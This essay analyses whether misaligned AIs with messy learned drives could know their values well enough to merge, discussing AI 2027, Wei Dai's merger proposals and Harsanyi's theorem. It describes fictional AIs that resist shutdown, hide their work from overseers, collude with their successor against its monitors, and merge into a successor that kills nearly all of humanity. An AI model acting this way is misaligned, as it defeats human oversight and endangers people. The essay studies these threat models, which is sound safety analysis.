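# Whether misaligned AIs with messy learned drives know their own values well enough to merge them

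## What AI 2027 says about the AIs' drives and their merger

*AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story. It follows two fictional rival companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China, as their AI systems take over more and more of the work of building the next ones. Eventually each side has a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the "race" ending, one of two, OpenBrain keeps using a system that shows signs of working against the company. About two years later, the American and Chinese AIs settle their rivalry by designing a joint successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both and then kills nearly all of humanity.

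The AIs on both sides are misaligned, which means that their goals differ from the ones their developers tried to give them. In the race ending they build a successor that is supposed to carry both sides' values, but AI 2027 says that the American AI has not worked out what it wants. This raises the question of whether such systems could state their values, agree on a combination and encode it. Deception between the two would add further problems, but the question would remain even if each side honestly reported everything it knew about itself.

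### How Agent-4 gets its drives

A drive is a learned tendency to pursue or favour something, which may conflict with other drives and hold only in some situations. For example, a man whose parents praised him for clearing his plate may still finish every meal at home, even when he is full and wants to lose weight, yet readily leave food in restaurants. In AI 2027, training gives AIs drives in a similar way. An agent that understands its task clearly is more likely to complete it, so training strengthens a drive towards clear understanding.

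The race ending of AI 2027 centres on Agent-4, which OpenBrain has running by September 2027. Its drives began to develop in its predecessor, Agent-3. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. This works at first, but training on long practical tasks then erodes this character. The meaning of "honest" loosens until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. The balance between principles also shifts, so that lying becomes acceptable when a task requires it. Agent-3 initially gathers information and resources in order to be a better assistant. Reasoning from that purpose each time uses computation, so training gradually removes the step, and Agent-3 comes to gather them as an end in itself.

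Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through far more of this training, which leaves it with drives to write working code, identify problems quickly and budget computing power well, along with less explicit drives towards knowledge and power. Kokotajlo and colleagues sum up the result as a wish to keep doing AI research, keep growing in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. OpenBrain wanted Agent-4 to absorb a written specification of goals and rules, but Agent-4 has come to treat it as an external nuisance, roughly as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations.

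These drives belong to "Agent-4", a collective of some 300,000 copies working together. A single copy has no drive to preserve itself, because copies routinely stop and start during research, but the collective seeks to preserve itself and expand. Any statement of Agent-4's values would therefore have to describe what the collective wants, which may differ from what any one copy would report.

A set of drives like this differs from a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent's choices amount to seeking the highest expected number. Suppose a commuter gives 10 to arriving on time and dry, 6 to arriving on time but wet, and 0 to arriving late. Cycling always gets her there on time, with an even chance of rain, so its expected number is half of 10 plus half of 6, or 8. The bus keeps her dry but runs late three times in ten, which gives 7, so she cycles. Anyone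 who had her numbers could make the choice for her. An AI with such a rule could in principle pass it to a successor or a negotiating partner, but Agent-4 has no such rule. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement on what AIs might want, Kokotajlo (2025) grants that the utility model can represent almost any behaviour, but objects that it leads people to picture agents pursuing long-term goals unconstrained by principles. He argues that a trained system may instead balance several goals or switch between them by context.

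In the April 2027 chapter of AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that the idea of an AI's "true goals" is a massive oversimplification, but they have no better theory to replace it. Six months later, Agent-4 faces the same problem in understanding its own goals.

### From the "punt" to Consensus-1

In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, whose main job is now to design the next system, Agent-5. OpenBrain expects Agent-5 to follow the written specification, but Agent-4 intends it to serve Agent-4, and so has to decide what that would mean. AI 2027 presents this as a philosophical problem as well as a technical one. Agent-4 has to work out which of its preferences are its "real" goals, and which are urges it would not endorse or strategies it picked up for getting something else.

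Agent-4 decides to "punt" on most of these questions. It gives Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. That means accumulating power and resources and removing threats, so that the Agent-4 collective can grow and flourish in whatever ways it wants to. This is a deferred goal, meaning that it refers to whatever an agent turns out to want without specifying what that is.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Agent-5's goal is different from Agent-4's. Agent-4's goal-structure is a confusing mess of drives, heuristics and ideals, like that of many humans. Agent-4 chooses the simple goal for its successor because it expects this to help it achieve its own complicated goals, about which it still has a lot of philosophy and "soul-searching" to do.

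In November, Agent-4 comes to understand its own cognition through interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally and why. It then rewrites its tangled circuits into something closer to readable program code, and the new system is Agent-5. AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as a "kludgy mess of competing drives", whereas Agent-5 acts with strategic focus. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running as one of the systems that monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 colludes with its successor.

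DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, enters the story in early 2028, when it is mildly superhuman. It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. Their goals differ somewhat, so the two are not natural allies, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

The American party to that agreement is Agent-5. It can state its goal in a sentence, and it can say what it needs in the near term, since power and safety are useful to Agent-4 on almost any account of what Agent-4 wants. But if DeepCent-2 asked what Agent-5 would eventually like done with the asteroid belt, the full answer would depend on what Agent-4 concludes about its own values.

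In AI 2027, America and China have both built up enormous arsenals by 2029 on their AIs' advice. The superintelligences then propose a peace in which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The humans are told that it will desire the flourishing of both nations and of everyone else. In fact, Consensus-1 is a genuine compromise between the two AIs, and it inherits the distorted values of both.

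Consensus-1 is the product of a merger, in which two AIs build a joint successor whose goals combine theirs and hand it their resources. Each parent's bargaining weight is the share of influence its values get in the successor. Two restaurant owners who combine their businesses can negotiate a similar share, how much of the new menu comes from each, because each already has a menu. AI 2027 gives no weights for Consensus-1 and does not describe what account of its own values either side brought to the design.

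An appendix to AI 2027 discusses how hard it would be for two AIs to agree to replace themselves with a joint successor. It says that designing the successor is impossible today but will be easy once superintelligence alignment is solved, because an AI that can be aligned to a specification can also be aligned to a treaty. It predicts more difficulty with the replacement itself, since each side must check that the other is really replacing its old systems. The reasoning about treaties is sound as far as it goes, but a treaty, like a specification, is written down before anyone aligns an AI to it. Agent-4's values have not yet been written down, and the appendix does not explain who would do that or how.

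The story's last scene suggests what Consensus-1 took those values to be. By 2035 the surface of the Earth has become what AI 2027 calls "Agent-4's version of utopia", covered with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. It also contains bioengineered human-like creatures that sit in office-like surroundings all day, look at readouts and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. The creatures are a strange detail, given that Agent-4 once set out to separate its real goals from urges it didn't endorse. One would expect training under human and automated evaluators to leave behind a taste for approval. The text leaves open whether Agent-4 reflected on this taste and decided to keep it, or whether nobody ever sorted the drives and Consensus-1 simply satisfied as many of them as it could.

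### Three kinds of self-knowledge

"Knowing one's own values" can mean knowing how one's mind works, what one now tends to choose, or what one would endorse on reflection. AI 2027 moves between these meanings without distinguishing them. A surgeon who accepts every extra shift may have read enough neuroscience to explain why finishing an operation feels rewarding. She may also know from years of experience that she will say yes the next time the hospital calls. Neither is enough for her to know whether, after a long look at her health and her marriage, she would want to remain someone who says yes.

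Agent-4's problem in October 2027 is working out what it endorses. Its breakthrough in November is in understanding how its mind works, which does not by itself solve that problem. AI 2027 makes the two easy to confuse by describing them only a few paragraphs apart and comparing Agent-4 to a software engineer who reduces tangled code to a few elegant lines. An engineer can check the new code against the old, since both should give the same output. But AI 2027 describes Agent-4's old circuits as containing millions of conflicting heuristics and imperatives. Where two of them conflict, simplifying the circuits means deciding which one should win, and even a perfect map of the circuits does not determine which one that is.

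In the supplement, Kokotajlo distinguishes between internally represented, behavioural and externally presented goals. Internally represented goals are the criteria a system applies when it explicitly evaluates possible plans. Behavioural goals are those its choices are best described as pursuing, and externally presented goals are those it professes to others. He observes that these often differ in humans and corporations. A company may cite its humanitarian mission for every decision and still be best described as maximising profit wherever the mission leaves room for argument. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* similarly distinguishes the goals a system explicitly holds from those implicit in its structure, and adds that a system can adopt explicit goals largely inconsistent with its inherent ones. An AI could therefore report its goals sincerely and still misdescribe its behavioural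 goals. Even if its explicit and behavioural goals matched perfectly, it might not endorse them after further thought.

Closing that last gap is usually called extrapolation, which means working out what an agent would value if it knew more, reflected further and resolved its inner conflicts. A daughter does this on a small scale when she chooses medical treatment for a father who can no longer speak by asking what he would want if he understood the diagnosis and had time to think it over. The answer may differ from anything he ever said. If extrapolation reaches a point where further reflection no longer changes the agent's values, those are its settled values. It may not always reach that point.

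How much self-knowledge a merger requires depends on what the merging AIs want from it. If they would accept a successor that makes the choices they would make now, they could need only to know their present tendencies and understand their own workings well enough to reproduce them. If they care about their real goals, as Agent-4 apparently does in October, they also need to know what they would endorse.

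Even the less demanding option is harder than it looks, because a successor to two superintelligences will face choices unlike anything in its parents' training. Kokotajlo compares this to two friends who profess the same values, then take an introductory philosophy class and find that they disagree strongly about runaway trolleys and infinite ethics. One of them might even have answered differently after seeing a different film the night before. An AI's goals may likewise be stable in situations close to its training but extend to new ones partly at random. Agent-4 was trained largely on coding and research, and its tendencies there may be a poor guide to how it would want a solar system arranged.

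### What the authors leave open

AI 2027 never says when the soul-searching ends, or whether it does. The AIs have plenty of time for it. Agent-4's copies think so fast that a year of work passes inside the collective every week, and the Agent-5 collective lives through an estimated century or so in the first half of 2028. They could use that time to reflect on their values, but their values could also change during it. According to another footnote, Agent-4's collective goes through about a decade of "history" in two months, long enough for new ideas to spread among the copies, mutate and evolve. The last footnote on the subject, attached to the scene of 2035, still describes Agent-4's goals as a complicated mess that "roughly amounted to" impressive research, knowledge, resources and the power of the collective. AI 2027 also doesn't mention whether any copy of Agent-4 is still running once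 Consensus-1 takes over. If none is, someone else must finish the soul-searching.

AI 2027 says even less about the drives of the Chinese AIs. The same footnote mentions that China's counterpart of Agent-4 also has a place in the utopia and may have somewhat different goals or drives, but it leaves out the details "because it didn't seem important". The details probably don't matter for the fate of humanity in the story, but they matter a good deal for the merger, since one cannot judge how hard two sets of values are to combine when only one of them has even a rough description. The two sets might overlap considerably, because DeepCent spent part of 2027 training further on the stolen weights of Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model. DeepCent-2 and Agent-4 could therefore share some ancestry, though AI 2027 does not trace DeepCent-2's descent. It is also unclear whether DeepCent-2 pursues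 goals of its own or, like Agent-5, serves an earlier and messier system.

*AI 2027* presents all these goals as guesses. It introduces its account of Agent-4's psychology as one specific hypothesis, adopted for concreteness in a field with no consensus, and adds that Agent-4 might quite plausibly care about humans to some extent. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that an AI's goals are very hard to predict and that the team forced itself to name particular ones. Agent-4's drives are proxies, which are goals that went along with reward in training, including broadly useful ones such as knowledge and power. In the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland each put the chance that such goals would feature prominently in a system at the level of Agent-3 at 50 percent, while co-author Thomas Larsen put it at 80 percent. For the goals in the written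 specification, Kokotajlo gave 25 percent, Lifland 40 percent and Larsen 5 percent.

*AI 2027*'s general picture of a mess of drives is better supported than any specific drive it lists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly attributes much of the problematic behaviour of real systems to a "kludge of motivations" that performs well in training, rather than to a coherent misaligned goal. *AI 2027*'s dates are less certain, but the problem of merging does not depend on them. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for human-level general AI, with median estimates somewhat later. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed.

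The form of the merger is a guess as well. In a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Consensus-1 works differently. Three AIs, one of them aligned with its American developers, divide outer space into shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent, and Consensus-1 enforces the division without blending anyone's values. Each party can keep working out what it wants within its own share. Even so, Consensus-1's designers are "not entirely confident" that they have built the agreement into its goals correctly. In a comment on that scenario, Kokotajlo admits that he had not previously thought carefully about what two different misaligned AIs would do if they considered cooperating in such circumstances.

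There are four views on whether the merger in *AI 2027* could work. The most optimistic is that AIs this capable can discover their values by studying their own workings and reflecting on what they find, then combine them as they would any two known sets of goals. Sceptics reply that learned values are too entangled with the rest of a network for anyone to separate them out and pass them on. *AI 2027 Response* raises a related doubt about whether Agent-4 could trust Agent-5. A more practical view is that the AIs can merge before they know their values, by building a successor that protects both parents' interests while the values are still being worked out. The fourth view is that there may be no settled values to find, because reflection might never end, or might end in different places depending on the path it took.

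## The view that AIs can find their values and combine them

The idea that two AIs might settle their differences by building a joint successor is much older than *AI 2027*. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. The companies can trade, but then they have to pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge instead, they avoid some of these costs, but for as long as the merged firm exists, its owners have to monitor the managers and staff, who partly pursue their own interests.

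Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this lasting burden. Two AIs would create a third that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. The new AI would have no interests beyond the agreed ones. The original AIs would only need to check, while building it, that it would pursue those interests, which Dai expected to be much easier than verifying what an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

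Dai also cautioned that the proposal assumes an intelligent system optimises a utility function, which he had argued against elsewhere. He tentatively suggested that an AI might first complete the goals that do not fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, and that its work on the remaining goals could then count as optimisation. On this account, Agent-4 would finish its soul-searching before the merger.

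### Values handshakes

Ten years later, Scott Alexander, who went on to write much of the story in *AI 2027*, called the same idea a "values handshake" in an essay. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carried the essay that April. Alexander imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, they would use up resources, the winner would be weaker against any third party, and the loser might destroy things out of spite. Fighting may also be pointless, since both superintelligences could probably predict who would win.

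If both AIs agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning, they can rewrite themselves as a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander prefers this to dividing the universe by territory. Some matter may be better suited to paperclips and some to thumbtacks, and a single AI can put each to its best use without trading. It can also present a united front to outsiders.

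Consensus-1 is a values handshake. It ends an arms race between two heavily armed AIs that, as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it, "didn't want to have to fight each other". As in Alexander's example, the bargaining weights might come from each side's chances of winning a war. But his paperclip AI can tell at once whether a 60–40 mix is a good offer because it knows exactly what it wants, while Agent-4 would first have to find out what its own values are.

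Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He argued that if AIs can merge, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans shouldn't count on such laws to protect them too. He added that an AI that allows people to shut it down or alter it probably can't merge with one that doesn't, which could put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

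The economist Robin Hanson objected to the proposal, finding it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordination than humans. He had written earlier that even agents with perfectly matching values can coordinate poorly. Dai replied that most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values. He added that AI designers will be able to explore a much wider range of minds than evolution has, and that some of these minds are bound to coordinate better than people do. Another reader objected that AIs would still have to bargain over how to split the gains from cooperation. Dai thought that enforcing deals was usually harder, but he also suggested that AIs with introspective access to their utility functions could use formal bargaining methods, which take those functions as inputs. This would help a paperclip maximiser but not Agent-4, which has no utility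 function to look up.

The view still has serious supporters. Dai's November 2025 list of neglected AI risks, *Problems I’ve tried to legibilize*, includes the possibility that AIs' ability to coordinate well will concentrate resources and power. A month later, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that economists usually assume a fixed set of agents with given preferences. If AIs can merge and act on a joint utility function, that assumption fails, and so may much of what economics predicts about trade and competition.

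### Combining values without writing them down

One reply to Dai's 2019 post raised the problem that *AI 2027* later dramatised. Even if an advanced AI behaves as though it were maximising a utility function, that function may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is very hard to state. Dai answered that the AIs probably don't need to state it. They only need to isolate the parts of their networks that represent their values and optimise for a weighted average of the outputs.

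Dai's scheme for combining two AIs' values works roughly like judging in figure skating. A judge may be unable to explain what makes one performance more beautiful than another, yet still give each a mark. If two judges with different tastes mark every skater, the organisers can average the marks and name a winner without a written theory of beauty from either judge. In Dai's scheme, part of each AI's network provides the scores. For each plan it considers, the successor runs both parts on the expected result and averages their scores. It then chooses the plan with the highest average.

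This answer removes much of the difficulty, because it means an AI could pass on values that it can't describe, much as people can recognise a face they can't draw. But the network must contain a part that scores outcomes and still works when separated from the rest. Sceptics doubt that networks contain such a part. Dai replies that AIs whose values do separate cleanly would outcompete the others.

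Dai conceded that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to set the weights. One reason is that the scores have no common unit. If one skating judge marks out of 10 and the other out of 100, a plain average lets the second judge decide almost every contest. The judges' rankings don't reveal the difference in scale, because multiplying all of a judge's marks by ten leaves that judge's ranking unchanged. Two AIs could agree on a convention, for example that each side's worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. But then they would have to know which outcomes each network scores highest and lowest, and both may be far outside anything the network has ever evaluated.

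In 2023 Dai addressed a broader version of the objection. A sceptic had written that AIs seemed increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so saying they could merge was not much better than saying humans could. The sceptic compared two AIs reading each other's source code to two people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

Dai's main answer was that repeated self-improvement will probably give an AI a utility function eventually, or some other stable and explicit representation of its values. An AI that keeps redesigning itself risks accumulating accidental changes to its values. With an explicit statement of its values, it can check each new version against the original. Dai argued that such a statement would also make the AI harder to manipulate and easier to cooperate with.

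He added that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. The closest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together. In an earlier exchange about this comparison, Dai had observed that parents usually hand over their resources as late as possible, while merging AIs would do so as soon as possible. Another reader pointed out that noble families used to arrange marriages for much the same purpose as Dai's mergers, to avoid damaging conflicts.

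The argument from self-improvement gives an AI a good reason to want explicit values, and Agent-4 does replace itself with something far more orderly. But that reason doesn't determine which values the AI should write down. Dai himself noted that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage both in making their values explicit and in merging. An AI with messy drives might therefore be under pressure to adopt a simple set of values because it is simple, even if it represents those drives badly.

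### How Agent-4 could study its own drives

*AI 2027* contains the most detailed account of how an AI might get from messy learned drives to an explicit design. Agent-4 starts out understanding how an AI's goals work about as poorly as human researchers do, with a few ad hoc methods for changing them. But it can put all its copies on the problem, each a superhuman researcher thinking at 60 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons for it to choose interpretability research. The work is hard for humans to follow, which helps Agent-4 hide what it is doing, and it depends less on computing power, the scarcer resource, than on intellectual labour.

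Agent-4 starts by running huge numbers of small experiments on tiny neural networks and developing theories to explain the odd things networks do. One such oddity is grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule, long after it seemed to have stopped improving. Another is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

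Next, Agent-4 distils the tiny models, using the new theories to find algorithms that do the same work as a network but are more efficient and understandable. Human researchers have already reverse-engineered how some small networks add numbers. Agent-4 would extend this to recognising images and to predicting text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Agent-4 then tests which of these techniques still work on larger networks and improves them until they scale efficiently. Finally, it applies them to itself and identifies its important circuits, which it can then rewrite to produce Agent-5.

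Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this process to make the AI more capable and easier to read. Training improves a network through many small changes, each of which has to help immediately, so the network can get stuck with a design that only a large change would improve. Training also tends to produce collections of special-purpose tricks where a general method would do better. Language models, for example, are much worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator. An AI that understood its own circuits could replace its arithmetic tricks with a built-in calculator.

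The arithmetic example also shows why untangling circuits would not by itself determine which drives count. Agent-4 can tell that replacing a bundle of multiplication tricks with a proper algorithm is an improvement, because 17 times 24 is 408 whatever the old circuits produced. It has no such answer to check against when two of its drives conflict.

An optimist can reply that Agent-4 already trades its drives off against each other whenever it acts. Suppose an experiment would impress its evaluators but use up a month's allocation of computing power. Some part of the network determines whether Agent-4 runs it. With good enough interpretability, Agent-4 could find that part and work out how much computing power it would give up to impress its evaluators, and how that amount changes from one situation to another. It could then build the same tradeoffs into its successor. This is a strong reply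 if all Agent-4 wants is a successor that chooses as it would choose now.

In *AI 2027*, however, Agent-4 wants to separate its "real" goals from urges that it doesn't endorse. Interpretability could help here too. It might show that Agent-4's curiosity began as a means of completing tasks and now operates whether or not there is a task. But Agent-4 could take this history as a reason to drop the curiosity as a leftover, or to keep it because it no longer depends on anything else. Human plans for interpretability avoid this difficulty because people have usually decided beforehand what they want to remove. *The Story So Far*, an introduction to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the practical aim as finding the circuits responsible for faults such as dishonesty and bias, and then redesigning them. Agent-4 has no comparable list of faults to look for in its own drives.

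The order of events in the story allows some optimism that Agent-4's successor could know its own values. Agent-4 put off the question of its real goals before it had the best tools for answering it. By the merger, its successor has had those tools for well over a year and could have used them to return to the question.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the search succeeds and each AI enters the negotiations with a utility function. Dai proposed a weighted average of the two. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) showed that, under certain assumptions, a society combining its members' preferences has to use a weighted sum. If a society can have two members, the same reasoning applies to an AI formed by merging two others, which suggests that Dai's weighted average is more than a convenient choice.

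The philosophers Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the assumptions with very little mathematics. Each parent and the successor must all rank uncertain prospects in the orderly way that expected utility theory requires:

- They can compare any two prospects.
- Their rankings never go round in a circle.
- If they prefer one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both doesn't reverse the preference.
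- If they rank three prospects from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The remaining assumption is what economists call the Pareto condition. If both parents consider one prospect at least as good as another, so does the successor, and if one parent also strictly prefers it, the successor does too. Under these assumptions, the successor must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the parents' utilities, with fixed weights.

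Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the central step of the proof with two people and some fruit, but the step applies equally well to AIs. Suppose AI A cares only about getting an observatory and AI B only about getting a particle collider. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether the successor builds both or neither. In another, the successor builds only the observatory on heads and only the collider on tails. Each parent has an even chance of getting what it wants in either gamble, so neither parent prefers one gamble to the other. By the Pareto condition, the successor can't prefer one either. If building neither has a value of zero, then half the value of building both must equal half the value of the observatory alone plus half the value of the collider alone. The value of building both is therefore the sum of the separate values.

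Critics of Harsanyi have objected that these utility numbers may not measure anyone's well-being, in which case the theorem does little to support utilitarianism as a moral theory. This objection hardly matters for a merger, because the AIs want a successor that serves their preferences, and the numbers represent those preferences by construction.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Harsanyi thought that whether they have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available. In a merger, the AIs would set them by bargaining. The theorem also assumes complete preferences, which a system with conflicting drives may not have. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, relaxes that assumption to allow for agents that can't rank some pairs of options. It represents each agent by a set of utility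 functions instead of a single one, and the combined preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums. This suggests that Agent-4 could take part in a merger without having resolved every conflict among its drives. But the successor might inherit the gaps in its preferences, and its designers would have to decide what it does when it can't rank its options.

Two AIs might also refuse a successor of the kind that Harsanyi's theorem requires. Dai noticed this two months after his original proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) gives the example of one AI that wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 percent turned into staples. Neither values anything less. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. If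 the staple AI could see that its goal was less likely to succeed, it would never agree to the merger. It would want something close to an even chance, perhaps from a coin toss. But in standard decision theory a coin toss is never better than both of its possible results, so the successor would have no reason to toss the coin. Differing beliefs can cause a similar problem. Two AIs that each trust their own guess at the combination of a safe may refuse to merge into one that averages their beliefs and so trusts neither guess.

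### A merger in which everything goes well

An invented example illustrates what the optimistic view promises. AI A and AI B each care about three projects, which might be laboratories, data centres and space probes. They have to divide a fixed stock of resources among them. A gives the projects weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while B gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Both have diminishing returns, so that doubling a project's share is worth the same whether the share was small or large to begin with. The natural logarithm, written ln, has this property. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of the three projects, the utilities are:

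A's utility = 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.3 ln x₂ + 0.1 ln x₃

B's utility = 0.1 ln x₁ + 0.3 ln x₂ + 0.6 ln x₃

A is the stronger party and has a bargaining weight of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for B. The successor therefore maximises 0.8 times A's utility plus 0.2 times B's. Collecting the terms for each project gives:

Joint utility = 0.5 ln x₁ + 0.3 ln x₂ + 0.2 ln x₃

A small increase in a project's share raises the joint utility at a rate equal to the project's joint weight divided by its current share. If this rate were higher for one project than for another, the successor could gain by moving resources from the second to the first. The rate is therefore the same for all three projects at the best division, so the shares are proportional to the joint weights. Since the shares and the joint weights both add up to 1, each project's share equals its joint weight.

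| Project | A's weight | B's weight | Joint weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 20% |

On its own, A would have chosen 60, 30 and 10 percent. It accepts 50 percent instead of 60 for its favourite project, and in return B joins the arrangement.

To reach this result, the two sides needed to know several things:

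- They knew which projects they cared about. A fourth project that A valued but had overlooked would have received nothing.
- They knew how much they cared about each one relative to the others.
- They knew how quickly their returns diminish. If each project's value had grown in simple proportion to its share, the successor would have put everything into project 1, which B values least.
- They had a common scale for their utilities. If A had reported weights of 6, 3 and 1, its own choices would have stayed the same, but the division would have shifted to about 59, 30 and 11 percent, and B's effective bargaining weight would have dropped from 20 percent to about 2.
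- They knew A's bargaining weight, which in a values handshake would depend on who would win a war.

Dai's idea of using parts of the networks as judges would shorten this list. If A and B each had a reliable judge, the successor could try many divisions, average the two judges' scores and settle on 50, 30 and 20 percent. Nobody would have to learn that A's first weight was 0.6. The judges would supply the projects, the relative weights and the diminishing returns, but the AIs would still need to agree on a scale and a bargaining weight.

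The AIs would also need to be confident that the judges represent what they really want. A might reflect for another century and conclude that its love of project 1 was only a habit from training. By then, half of the resources would already be committed to project 1, because the calculation works the same way whether or not the judges represent what A really wants.

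## The view that learned values cannot be separated out

Dai's plan to use part of each network as a judge works only if an AI can take that part out and it still functions. Dai himself said that the parts of a network that hold its values might be too intertwined with everything else for the AI to isolate them. He also said this might get worse as the AI gets smarter, so that its understanding of itself would never catch up with its complexity.

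### Why values might be entangled

Values depend on knowledge. A mother who wants her son to be happy relies on years of learning to read his face and his silences. A stranger given her wish without that knowledge would want the boy to be happy but couldn't tell when he was. Agent-4's drive towards impressive research similarly relies on whatever its network has learned about what makes research impressive. A separate judge would need that knowledge to score anything, and including all of it might mean including most of Agent-4.

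An AI could respond by keeping the whole network as the judge. The successor would describe each plan to a complete copy of Agent-4 and ask for a score. This would avoid having to separate Agent-4's values from the rest of the network, but the successor would have to run Agent-4 every time it made a serious decision. Agent-4 would also have to understand plans from a system more intelligent than itself. If it couldn't follow a plan, it would be scoring the successor's description rather than the plan itself.

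The sceptic who in 2023 compared reading source code to reading brain scans thought that AIs would need much better interpretability before they could coordinate in this way. The sceptic also doubted that AIs could avoid this need by running copies of each other in a test environment, because building a realistic one would be hard for them for the same reasons it is for people.

Gatlen Culp's *AI 2027 Response* applies the entanglement objection to Consensus-1, arguing that a model's values are "fused together with its entire architecture", so the two AIs could not easily extract them and transplant them into a successor. Culp estimates a 90.1 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this with over 99 percent accuracy, and thinks it could take far longer. The AIs might then give up on merging and fight.

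Culp presents the figure as an intuition, despite its decimal point, and qualifies the standard of accuracy with "whatever that might mean". The reasoning is a thought experiment in which the work of extracting values grows exponentially with the size of a network, so doubling the size could multiply the time many times over. Culp gives no evidence for this growth rate. Some tasks, such as copying a network, grow only in proportion to its size. Extraction could be similar if an AI can study a network piece by piece, but not if each piece makes sense only in light of all the others.

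Even if Culp is right about the year, Consensus-1 remains possible, because Agent-5 has more than a year between its creation and the merger. Culp is more doubtful about the earlier handover from Agent-4 to Agent-5, which takes about a month in the story. Culp gives Agent-4 a 7.4 percent chance of aligning its successor well enough in that time, and a 21.3 percent chance of believing that it had. These estimates are also intuitions, but the gap between them suggests that any AI that builds a successor before it understands its own values may approve a poor copy.

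### Whether competition would favour separable values

Dai answered the entanglement objection by arguing that AIs with cleanly separable values could probably be almost as intelligent as AIs without them. They could merge with one another and avoid losses from conflict, so they would outcompete any AIs that couldn't.

This argument may be right about a population as a whole. Companies with tidy accounts are easier to buy and sell, so they might dominate an industry after several decades. But this doesn't help two firms with chaotic accounts whose owners want to merge this month.

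*AI 2027* covers only a few years of competition between two sides. Agent-4's drives formed while OpenBrain was trying to speed up its research, before there was another superintelligence to merge with. Nothing in that training rewarded values that separate cleanly, and DeepCent had no more reason to reward them. If a version of Agent-4 with easily separable values had been five percent slower at research, OpenBrain would probably have chosen the faster version.

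The argument is stronger if AIs can redesign themselves. Agent-4 can foresee that separable values will be useful and build a successor that has them, without waiting for selection to produce them. Agent-5 seems to be such a successor, but its one-sentence goal only refers to Agent-4's values, which are no easier to separate than before.

Dai thought that simple values make merging easier, and that this is bad news for AI risk. Two paperclip maximisers could agree on terms while an AI with hundreds of conflicting drives was still working out what it valued. If the AIs that merged early took most of the resources, the latecomers would have to bargain over what was left. After many rounds of this, the values that controlled the future might do so mainly because they could be written down quickly.

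A deadline could have a similar effect on a merger between just two AIs. An AI in a hurry might list its four or five most obvious drives and leave out others that it would have wanted to keep.

### What single neurons reveal

How much time an AI would need depends partly on how readable networks are. A neuron in a network is a small unit that computes one number from its inputs and passes it on. For years, many researchers believed that superposition makes most neurons in large models respond to many unrelated things. So they trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the network's activity as a longer list of cleaner features, and studied those features.

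In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the tangle was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

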